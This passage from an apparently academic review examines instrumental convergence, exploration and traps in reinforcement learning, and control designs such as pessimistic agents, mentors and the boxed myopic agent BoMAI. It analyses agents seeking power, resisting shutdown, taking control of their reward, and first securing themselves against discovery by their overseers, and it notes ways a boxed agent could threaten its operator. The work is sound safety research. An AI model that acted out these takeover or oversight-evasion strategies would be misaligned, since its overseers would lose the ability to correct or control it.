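|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 29.2% | 47.2% |
| 9 | 10.0% | 3.6% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 3.1% |

When Sia's alternatives to the gamble are two certain outcomes, the effect of having a later choice outweighs the effect of leaving something to chance, so she is more likely to gamble than if she picked among her options at random. With nineteen certain outcomes, the effect of chance is the stronger one, and she is less likely to gamble than if she picked at random. An observer who knew about both biases but not her other options couldn't predict which way she would lean.

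An agent that is uncertain about its environment's dynamics would constantly face a conflict over whether to explore. It would expect unfamiliar territory to leave more to chance, but exploring that territory might also reveal options it doesn't yet know about.

The weak point in Gallow's argument is the assumption that an agent's desires are drawn at random. Gallow grants this for the sake of argument, because Bostrom's thesis is supposed to hold for almost any goal. But people are unlikely to build agents with random desires. They will want agents that carry out long projects, and most long projects require the agent to keep running and have resources. Tarsney also points out that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

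### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney asks how much we could predict if all we knew about an agent's goals was that it has some. He represents an agent's position by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it also extends the set in every direction, as extra money or energy might, every agent with any preference among outcomes will choose it, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

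Comparing the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that each option leaves available supports some familiar convergent means, such as survival and gathering information. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing. Gaining information without giving anything up never shrinks the set of available lotteries. But in most real choices, each option rules out a lottery that another leaves available, so neither set contains the other.

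Tarsney extends the ranking by relabelling outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. To prove that some pairs of options still can't be ranked, he uses a choice between two kinds of power over ten possible outcomes. With a veto, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. With a boost, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leave the others at 1/12 each.

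| The agent's goal | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Agents that are easy to please prefer the veto, which protects them from the worst outcome, while agents that are hard to please prefer the boost, which raises their chance of the best one. If we know nothing about the agents' goals, we can't say which kind is more common, so we can't predict whether a random agent would choose the veto or the boost. An average such as POWER does rank the two options, but the ranking depends on which goals we average over.

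The ranking becomes useful again as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both kinds of agent would want absolute power, so Tarsney expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of getting close to it. Instrumental convergence will be much less useful for predicting what agents do in a world like today's, where even the most powerful can't hope to get close, and where seeking power is risky and means giving up things like a quiet private life.

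People who fear a catastrophe can reply that this is enough for their argument, since they are worried about agents with a shot at near-absolute power. This is a good reply, but it depends on how such agents weigh the risk of failure. Tarsney leaves that calculation to future work, but a rough version is easy. Suppose outcomes have independent uniform values, and the agent can either accept one particular outcome or make a bid for power. If the bid succeeds, the agent can choose among a great many outcomes, so success is worth almost 1. If failure is worth 0 and the chance of success is $q$, the bid is worth about $q$, and about a share $q$ of goals favour it. With a one-in-ten chance of success, about 10 per cent of agents would make the bid. If failure instead led to another random outcome, about 55 per cent would.

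For an agent still learning its environment, $q$ is its own estimate. Few agents will have practised a takeover, so two equally capable agents could estimate $q$ very differently. An overconfident agent may attempt a takeover when a well-informed one would not.

### From useful to catastrophic

An agent that would benefit from power may still not seek it. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help most people achieve most of their aims, but few will try to become one because they don't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis first needs an account of what promoting a goal means, and that neither probability-based nor fit-based accounts yield a dangerous version of the thesis.

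Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, not just agents that pursue it. Money is useful to nearly everyone, and most people work to get some. But Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To show that an artificial agent would do the equivalent, one has to show that it gives such things very little weight, not just that its values are slightly off. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow anyone to get them to drink more.

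In Thorstad's view, the theorems on power-seeking don't close this gap. They show that agents have a reason to resist shutdown, which would matter once an agent was already trying to disempower people, but they don't show that an agent would try to do so.

He also doubts that counting goals can show even that agents would resist shutdown. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions, and designers could make agents safe by telling them about it. Anyone who objects that a sensible agent would see Dreamland as little better than being switched off has conceded that the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to what agents will do.

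I think the objection and the concession are both right, but we can still predict something about behaviour. A sensible agent sees little difference between one imaginary sheep and the next because few goals depend on it, whereas many goals depend on what happens in the physical world. So shutdown would still be a loss for most of the goals that people are likely to give a machine. But this conclusion now depends on a judgement about what goals are usually about, rather than on a theorem about rearranged rewards.

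Thorstad also argues that extreme misalignment is less likely in systems that have learned from a lot of human writing. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise the moral problem, but weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the means and a strong incentive to cause such harm.

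Thorstad's argument is weakest for an agent with a single goal that it can always serve a little better, such as Cohen's agent, which secures its own reward at people's expense. Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank because of his other values, but whether a machine has other values depends on how people designed and trained it. A machine without them might still hold back if it is uncertain about its environment's dynamics, because a bid for power could fail. But it has less reason to hold back as it learns which plans would work.

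## Whether exploring costs the agent its options

Agents usually learn which plans work by trying them, and some plans allow only one try. Whether an agent can learn while keeping its options therefore depends on what it might lose in a test. If tests use few resources and the agent can undo them, it learns more about what it can do without losing any options. But when a test might destroy the agent, learning about one option means risking all of them, so an agent that protects its options won't find out whether that one works.

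### Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only while it expects to gain more reward from what it learns than it gives up by exploring, so it can stop before it has found the best policy. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that involves no danger. An agent has two actions. The familiar one always gives a reward of 1/2. The other either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. The agent puts weight 1/2 on the second action always giving 0, and weight $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ on its reward of 1 starting at step $i$. The discount rate is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1.

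At step 0, trying the unfamiliar action once is worth $0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875$. The familiar action is worth 0.5, so the agent explores. Now suppose it tries the unfamiliar action at step 100 and gets nothing. The weight on "for ever" is then 102/103, and another try is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx0.455.$$

The agent never tries again. By the same arithmetic, a failure at step 8 is already enough to make it stop trying permanently. If the reward starts at step 200, the agent will keep collecting 1/2 per step forever when it could have had 1.

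Orseau proved that this can happen to any Bayes-optimal agent whose hypotheses include all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the argument, which uses a world where staying put gives a reward of 1/2 and exploring means a stretch without reward that lasts almost as long as the agent cares about. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of its own policy, so if it kept exploring, the value it expected each time it started would fall towards 0. But it always gives the true world at least some fixed weight, and it could get 1/2 in that world by staying put, so its expected value can't fall to 0. The agent must therefore stop exploring at some point. If the world later changes so that exploring gives a reward of 1, the agent won't find out. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

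### Agents that keep exploring

Theorists who want agents to avoid this fate ask for asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Let $V^*_\mu(h)$ be the best value available in the true environment $\mu$ after history $h$, and $V^\pi_\mu(h)$ the value of the agent's own policy. The strong version, already familiar from the knowledge-seeking agents, requires that in every environment of the class

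$$V^*_\mu(h)-V^\pi_\mu(h)\to0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

as the history grows. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to 0, and asymptotically optimal in mean if the expected gap does. The weak and in-mean versions allow the agent to make bad mistakes for ever, provided they become rare enough.

The best value is again the best achievable from the agent's current state, so an agent trapped in a pit still fully meets the standard.

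BayesExp, the reward-maximiser with bursts of information-seeking, meets the weak standard. A burst starts whenever the information the agent could gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time. Each burst lasts for one effective horizon, the number of steps that covers nearly all of the agent's discounted future. With a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, 459 steps cover 99 per cent of it. A shorter burst could miss a reward at the end of a long path.

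Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random, acts on it for an effective horizon, and then draws again. If the hypothesis overestimated the reward, acting on it exposes the error. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the optimal value goes to 0 for any countable class of environments that contains the true one.

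An optimistic agent acts as if the most favourable hypothesis it has not yet refuted were true. It either does as well as that hypothesis predicts or learns that the hypothesis is false. Inq, the strongly optimal agent that Cohen and colleagues presented in 2019, makes exploratory expeditions of every length. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it can abandon an expedition partway through. Inq has to decide at random whether to explore, because a deterministic agent that explores forever has moments when it is certain to explore and its value drops. Randomising lets Inq shrink the probability of exploring towards 0 without ever stopping for good.

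| Agent | Asymptotic optimality | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | None | |
| BayesExp | Weak | Effective horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | None on the horizon |
| Optimistic agents | Weak | Restricted class of environments |
| Inq | Strong | Effective horizon stays bounded |

Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal too, but Leike's thesis left that question open.

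These guarantees can require giving up a lot of reward. The thesis describes a row of levers in which the first gives slightly less than 1, one of the other $n$ gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. With 100 other levers and a first lever that gives 0.999, a Bayes-optimal agent with a suitable discount rate pulls the first lever a hundred times and loses 0.1. Thompson sampling tries about fifty levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. Thompson sampling also did worse than an approximation of AIXI in the small mazes of Aslanides and colleagues. The sampled hypothesis placed the reward on one tile, so the agent went there and waited. If the tile was more than six steps away, it was too far for the agent to plan a route, and the agent did nothing useful.

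### Destroyed or incapacitated

None of these methods for forcing exploration treats irreversible tests differently from reversible ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under one assumption about the environment, any agent with an asymptotic guarantee for all computable environments is eventually destroyed or incapacitated.

The paper leaves the meaning of "destroyed" open on purpose. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. It could even mean that a particular person, shown the agent's history, would say it looked like that of a destroyed agent. The choice of meaning doesn't matter because the theorem covers any event.

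An agent is "incapacitated" when it can no longer bring about its own destruction. Destruction is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which some plan of fixed length would destroy the agent with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, and inaccessible otherwise. Cohen and colleagues admit that "incapacitated" is an odd word for a chess program that cannot destroy itself. But they argue that for an agent in the real world this would be a huge loss of ability, since even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the means to kill himself.

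The No Heaven assumption is that no course of action in the environment brings a value approaching the maximum, which would mean nearly perfect reward forever. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because destruction may remain accessible in situations so rare that their share of the agent's time shrinks to zero. The agents that theorists have constructed are also destroyed or incapacitated, even without the assumption.

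The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent keeps returning to a room with an unmarked button, but stops pressing it after $n$ presses. Imagine a world identical to the real one until press $n+1$, after which every reward is the maximum possible. A program could simulate this world, so the guarantee must hold there too. But the agent would have exactly the same experiences in it, because it never presses the button again. Each time it entered the room, it would miss the chance to get the maximum rewards, so the gap between its value and the best possible value would never close. That contradicts the guarantee, so the agent must keep pressing the button forever. The same reasoning applies to every computable plan of fixed length and every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

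If each attempt at one of those plans has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this upper bound is about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and less than 1 per cent after 500.

The theorem also implies that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent can't keep an irreversible option open forever, although a simple version of option-seeking would lead us to expect it to. For example, if the agent can burn down an irreplaceable forest, it will eventually either do so or lose the ability to, because the theorem treats burning the forest like any other event.

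It is less clear how far this result applies to real agents. The theorem doesn't specify when the destruction happens. Asymptotic guarantees don't constrain behavior over any finite period, so an agent could satisfy one and still behave cautiously for longer than anyone would run it. "Incapacitated" also includes some agents in strong positions, such as one that has locked away every means of its own destruction but controls a great deal else.

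The proof also depends on taking every computable possibility seriously, including worlds where the next press of a button leads to paradise for no reason. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An agent with a guarantee for all computable worlds has to settle it. An agent that gives the possibility a tiny weight and stays on the ground loses the guarantee. AIXI does this if, given its prior and experience, it judges that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable. Stopping early was a disadvantage in the harmless example with two actions, but it keeps the agent alive when tests can kill it.

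### Worlds without permanent mistakes

Most theory about exploration avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic. Cohen and colleagues use this term to mean that from any state, the agent can reach every other state with probability 1 by following a suitable policy. Under this assumption, the agent can eventually undo any mistake.

With this assumption theorists can prove more than asymptotic optimality. They can limit an agent's regret, measured against following the best policy from the beginning. The thesis cites a result for MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions in which regret after $t$ steps is at most of the order of

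$$d\,S\sqrt{A\,t},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the diameter, a measure of how many steps the agent needs on average to get from one state to another. Since the total grows with the square root of $t$, the loss per step shrinks towards 0. But a single trap makes the diameter infinite, and the limit then guarantees nothing.

Leike and colleagues instead assume recoverability. If an agent behaves as badly as possible and then switches to the best policy, it must be able to regain nearly all the value it would otherwise have had, and the shortfall must vanish over time. Under this assumption and some conditions on discounting, the regret of Thompson sampling also grows more slowly than time. The assumption is easier to satisfy if the agent becomes more far-sighted as it ages, because it then has longer to recover. If its horizon stays the same length, the assumption is very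 strong, and an environment can fail it even if the agent can undo every mistake there.

An ergodic environment can't contain a shutdown state, because no path leads out of shutdown. The agent can always return to any option it leaves, so exploring only takes time. This removes both the danger of exploring and the main reason for self-preservation. Free exploration in an ergodic environment is therefore weak evidence that an agent would risk its survival to learn something.

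Cohen and colleagues think theorists shouldn't rely on an algorithm designed for a world where every mistake is recoverable to do fairly well in one where some aren't. Theorists often hope for this kind of robustness when they simplify their assumptions, and an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise does usually perform only a little worse with another. But an algorithm designed as if it could recover from everything can fail completely, because it isn't designed to avoid the one mistake it can't recover from.

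### Why traps prevent learning

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy illustrates the difficulty with two environments. In the first, action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one. In the second, the results are reversed. Suppose the good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0. An agent that chooses A loses nothing in the first environment and 1 per step in the second. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it loses an average of 0.5 per step in both. So no agent's regret can grow more slowly than time in both environments. Intelligence doesn't help, because the agent gets evidence about which environment it is in only after it chooses.

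Kosoy concludes that the fault lies in the usual definition of a learning guarantee, not in the agent. A Bayesian agent can still do what is best given its prior. If it has good reason to think that A is safe, it chooses A. But then its success depends on what it knew before it started, and even this kind of planning is computationally hard. Kosoy notes that researchers know how to approach Bayes-optimal behaviour efficiently only for priors that exclude traps. With traps, the problem is NP-hard even when the agent has only a few deterministic hypotheses to consider, which means that no efficient general method is known and most experts doubt that one exists.

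Other agents create traps by remembering what a machine has done. If a person sees a machine cheat, the machine can't return to the situation in which that person trusted it. An experiment that looks physically harmless, such as briefly covering a camera, can therefore have social effects that the machine can't undo.

Even without traps, the amount an agent has to learn is a poor guide to how many attempts it will need. In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent has to guess a password and start again after each wrong attempt. A password of 20 binary digits contains only 20 bits of information, but finding it takes about half a million attempts on average.

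A mentor can supply the knowledge the agent lacks. Cohen and colleagues summarise a result by Kosoy for MDPs with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only after seeing its mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret stays finite however long it runs. In the choice between A and B, a mentor who knew the environment would have to choose only once.

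### Mentee

Matching actions to states in this way doesn't work if the agent never sees the same state twice. Cohen and colleagues therefore designed Mentee, an agent for general computable environments that leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either maximises expected reward under its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose the action. It is more likely to let the mentor choose when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor's policy.

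If Mentee's effective horizon stays bounded and its hypotheses include the truth about both the environment and the mentor, the probability that it asks the mentor goes to 0, and its value becomes at least as high as the value of following the mentor. The probability of asking goes to 0 because Mentee's prior has finite entropy, so it can't keep expecting to learn a fixed amount forever. Its value becomes at least as high as the mentor's because it ends up accurately predicting what would happen under both its own policy and the mentor's, and would switch if the mentor's were better. Unlike an agent that only imitates, Mentee can also outperform its mentor.

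Cohen and colleagues tested the design on a 10 by 10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap, which gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor. The other learners kept exploring until they fell into a trap. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 ± 2.5 per cent of its steps.

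The comparison favours Mentee, because only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were. It also leaves out a plain Bayes-optimal agent. The learners started with equal weight on four possible contents for each cell: nothing, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. A perfect planner with those beliefs and no mentor would have little reason to enter an unfamiliar cell, since it would risk at least a one in four chance of losing 30 a step to gain at most 1. It would probably have stayed near the start, where it was safe but earned little reward. The experiment therefore shows how valuable a mentor's knowledge is, but it does not show that an agent without a mentor must explore recklessly.

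Mentee can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. A mentor may also avoid some dangers only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise them as dangerous. Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor's role to raising a child. Parents try to arrange the child's world so that she can break an arm but not her neck, until she knows enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

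### One possibly fatal test

An agent without a mentor has to weigh the danger itself. The example below shows how its choice depends on the risk and on how long it has left to act. The figures were calculated for this report.

An agent earns 1 per step and has $T$ steps left, with no discounting. It finds an unfamiliar machine and believes with probability $d$ that using it is lethal. If the machine isn't lethal, there is a one in five chance that it will double the agent's income for good, and otherwise it does nothing. Trying it takes five steps, during which the agent earns nothing. The agent can also spend 20 steps without income building a shield, which would save it from a lethal machine nine times in ten. Its three plans are worth

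$$\begin{aligned}\text{never test:}\quad & T\\ \text{test at once:}\quad & 1.2\,(1-d)\,(T-5)\\ \text{build the shield, then test:}\quad & \big[1.2\,(1-d)+0.9\,d\big]\,(T-25).\end{aligned}$$

The factor 1.2 is the average income after surviving a test of a machine that isn't lethal, and the term $0.9\,d$ covers the cases in which the shield saves the agent, which then goes back to its old work. The best plan is then as follows.

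| Chance that the machine is lethal | 20 steps left | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never tests | Tests at once | Tests at once | Tests at once |
| 1% | Never tests | Tests at once | Tests at once | Shield first |
| 10% | Never tests | Tests at once | Shield first | Shield first |
| 30% | Never tests | Never tests | Shield first | Shield first |
| 70% | Never tests | Never tests | Never tests | Never tests |

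A longer future gives the agent more reason to test the machine, but also more reason to build the shield first. At a 10 per cent risk, the shield is worth building if at least about 265 steps remain, and at 1 per cent if at least about 2,665 remain. A longer future doesn't justify every test, because the agent also loses more by dying. Without a shield, even an agent with an unlimited future won't test the machine if $d$ is above one in six. The shield raises that limit to two in three.

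A Thompson sampling agent ignores all this. At a 30 per cent risk, each draw has a 0.14 probability of selecting the hypothesis that the machine doubles the agent's income. When it does, the agent uses the machine without building the shield first, because the machine is safe under that hypothesis. After ten draws, there is a 78 per cent chance that the agent has tried the machine. An agent that valued only information and had nothing else left to learn would test in every cell of the table, including the bottom row, where the result gives about 1.1 bits of information.

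If the machine is harmless and the agent has time to benefit from it, seeking options and seeking knowledge lead to the same behaviour, so we can't tell from that behaviour which view is right. The cells in which the agent builds the shield support the view that uncertainty strengthens option-seeking. There the agent acquires protection so that it can learn what the machine does, and it would have no use for that protection if it already knew. This differs from quasi-option value, where the agent waits for news that will arrive anyway. In the bottom row, the agent keeps its options and remains ignorant, which is evidence against the view that uncertain agents generally seek knowledge.

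The same calculation applies to an agent that is unsure whether it can take control of its reward. Here the machine corresponds to the test with the camera, the lethal outcome to being switched off by the people watching, and the shield to anything that puts the agent beyond their reach. An agent that has a long future and sees a moderate risk of discovery would secure itself before running the test, as Cohen's argument about reward predicts. This supports Cohen's argument only for agents that value the reward signal itself.

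The case for unpredictability depends on $d$, which describes the agent's belief rather than the machine itself. Two agents with 1,000 steps left may face the same harmless machine. The first thinks it is 1 per cent likely to be lethal and uses it at once. The second thinks it is 70 per cent likely to be lethal and never uses it, so it never gets the experience that would correct its belief. An observer who knew both priors could predict both choices, but one who knew only the agents' goals and the true dynamics could not.

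## Whether caution about the unknown removes the incentive

Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left and thinks an unfamiliar machine is 10 per cent likely to be lethal. If it averages over its hypotheses, it builds a shield and then tests the machine, because this plan has a higher expected value than its familiar work. If it instead judges each plan by the worst result it considers plausible, building the shield and testing is worth only 877.5, because the machine may be lethal and the shield sometimes fails, while its familiar work is worth 1,000. The agent then never tests the machine, and it never builds the shield because it needed the shield only for the test.

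Most of the arguments so far assume an agent that averages over the ways its environment might work. If the incentive to take control of reward also depends on this averaging, designers might remove the incentive by building a more cautious agent that doesn't average.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent of this kind. A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets its pessimism. At each step the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal M^\beta$. The agent then follows the policy with the best worst case:

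$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^{\pi}(h).$$

In the machine example, the agent gives weight 0.72 to the machine doing nothing, 0.18 to it doubling the agent's income and 0.10 to it being lethal. At $\beta=0.95$ the set contains all three hypotheses. At $\beta=0.85$ it contains only the first two, whose combined weight is 0.90, so the agent ignores the risk of death. It still leaves the machine alone because the test might waste five steps.

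A worst-case planner has little reason to explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, as in the later design Mentee. The mentor can be a person or a policy that the designers trust. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the value of following that mentor in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also defers to the mentor whenever every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

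Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An event here is anything a program could recognise from the agent's history and its next action, such as "this action will cover the camera". For any such event $E$, let $\mu_E$ be a world identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which every reward is 0. Over the agent's whole life, the probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

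$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of that world. The designers don't need to describe $E$ or even think of it.

The proof works because no observation made before $E$ can distinguish $\mu_E$ from the true world. The ratio of their weights therefore never changes, and $\mu_E$ stays in the set if $\beta$ is close enough to 1. While it is there, any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or defers. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors kept AIXI in its room with a similar threat, but such a threat deters an averaging agent only if it gives the punishing world nearly all the weight, whereas it deters a pessimist as long as that world is in its set.

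The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If $\mu_E$ starts with a weight of one in a million and the designers will accept a 1 per cent chance of failure, $\beta$ must be at least $1-10^{-8}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first for a long time, which should raise the weights of both the true world and $\mu_E$. But the ratio of $\mu_E$'s weight to the true world's stays the same, and under a prior that favours short programs, that ratio is small for events that take a long program to recognise. Avoiding complicated catastrophes therefore requires more pessimism than avoiding simple ones.

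Many harmless events are unprecedented too, such as the agent's ten-thousandth action. The agent may consider it plausible that all reward will stop at that point, whatever it does. It then values every plan at 0 and defers to the mentor. When the mentor acts and the rewards continue, the agent discards the hypothesis.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with the same probability, causing an unprecedented event is useless to the agent for gaining reward, according to its own worst-case estimate. This is a direct exception to instrumental convergence. The result assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the worlds $\mu_E$ for the events in question.

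### The test of the camera again

The reversal shows in the agent's decision whether to test where reward comes from. As before, honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step, controlling the camera would yield 1, running the test subtracts 5, and 10,000 steps remain. Suppose the agent has only two models, the distal one (reward follows the number on the box) and the proximal one (reward follows what the camera sees), and gives them equal weight.

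| Plan | Distal model true | Proximal model true | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Test, then do what pays best | 5,995 | 9,995 | 7,995 | 5,995 |

The averaging agent runs the test, while the pessimistic agent keeps working. A longer future doesn't change its choice to keep working, because testing always loses 5 under the distal model.

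The protection in this example can fail, though. If dirt on the lens refutes the distal model, only the proximal model remains, and the pessimist covers the camera without needing a test. Cohen and Hutter's theorem handles this case by adding another model, in which all reward stops once the agent covers the camera. The worst case for covering it is then close to 0, compared with 6,000 for working. So the agent's restraint depends on having a broad set of hypotheses as well as on planning for the worst.

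### What pessimism costs

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to 0. Both results hold only in the limit, so they don't bound how long the agent performs badly or how often it needs help before then. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bound for any agent in environments this general.

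The agent also can't tell in advance whether something new will be good or bad. The first use of a better drug is as unprecedented as the first use of a new poison. The agent can still improve on its mentor by generalising from familiar actions. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

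Pessimism may even lead an agent to protect itself more by familiar means. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps, with a 10 per cent chance that a flood will destroy it after step 20. It can use the first 20 steps to build a wall that is certain to hold, but it earns nothing while building. Its expected reward is 92 without the wall and 80 with it, so an agent that maximizes expected reward doesn't build. A pessimistic agent compares the worst cases, which are 20 without the wall and 80 with it, and builds. Cohen and Hutter's theorem rules out only unprecedented acts, so it doesn't rule out building the wall if the agent's mentor has often built walls. Some ways of gathering resources or staying switched on also have plenty of precedent.

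In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen makes a related objection to another form of caution. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for keeping a safe state, such as its starting state, within reach. Cohen replies that control over the world helps an agent protect its way back to that state, as it helps with many other objectives. The proposal, designed to limit the agent's impact, could therefore make it seek power.

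Nobody can run Cohen and Hutter's agent on a problem of realistic size, because it has to compute beliefs over an enormous class of worlds. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen says he was trying to build a practical version and found it "tricky". He was encouraged by other researchers' design that pits two neural networks against each other, in which one looks for high reward while the other makes the task harder.

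### Short horizons and a sealed room

Pessimism, or risk aversion, is one of five approaches that Cohen and colleagues discuss in their 2022 paper on reward. The table lists the five approaches and the boxed agent described below, and shows which assumption of the argument each would break.

| Design | Assumption it would break | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | 2: the agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Theorems about an idealised agent |
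| Myopia | 4: the test costs little | Common in practice on short tasks |
| Boxed myopic agent | 5: some available action would secure the reward | Theorems about an idealised agent |
| Imitation | None directly: the agent doesn't plan for reward | Common in practice |
| Quantilisation | 2 | Simple theorems, and trials on small simulated tasks |
| Assistance games | Possibly 3: no strong bias against the proximal model | Mathematical models |

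A myopic agent cares only about rewards in the near future, so it may gain too little from testing the camera for the test to be worthwhile. Cohen is comfortable with an agent that maximises its reward over the next hour, since an hour is a short time to take over the world. But he worries that such an agent might break the clock, so that the signal ending the hour never arrives. Designers would then have to ask how long it takes to break a clock, which may be much less time than it takes to take over the world. He also expects many people to want agents that pursue long-term goals.

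*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a short horizon with physical isolation. Its agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic AI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who sets tasks and gives rewards. BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door to leave. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, and by the time the operator could do anything outside, BoMAI has already received all the reward it maximises.

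BoMAI's horizon limits which rewards it tries to maximize, but it can still use every past episode to predict them. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and is more likely to do so when BoMAI expects to gain more information. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects reward at least as well as the mentor and relies on the mentor less and less.

The room alone doesn't make BoMAI indifferent to outside power, because its plans depend on what it believes about reward. BoMAI plans each episode with the model it considers most probable, and that could be a false model in which events outside the room affect the episode's reward. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues give BoMAI a prior that penalises models for the memory they use. They assume that any such false model that predicts accurately needs more memory than the true one, since it has to represent more of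 the world. Under this assumption, a severe enough penalty brings the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models arbitrarily close to 1.

The argument depends mostly on that assumption, and there is little evidence for it. Cohen and colleagues found that, among programs scoring above the median on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This fits the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it doesn't show that a false model linking reward to the outside world must be larger than the true one.

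The theorem also covers only BoMAI's behavior in the limit. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), also makes only informal claims about this period.

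BoMAI still has an incentive to control its reward inside the room. It gains reward by convincing the operator, so a correct answer helps only if the operator can recognise it. It might also threaten the operator with harm outside, although he could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. Cohen says in the interview that the damage would be limited to "the brain of the operator". This slightly understates the risk, because people outside might build something faulty that the operator found convincing. But BoMAI would have no incentive to cause that harm, and people could correct the system after a failure they survived.

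BoMAI is an exception to the thesis that advanced agents seek power by default, if its assumptions hold. Cohen thinks it could be possible to build a secure room by restricting the operator's movements and adding tripwires that end the episode if information might leak. In the essay, he calls this "a bit of an ordeal" and expects few developers to accept it unless regulation requires it.

### Copying people, and doing a little better

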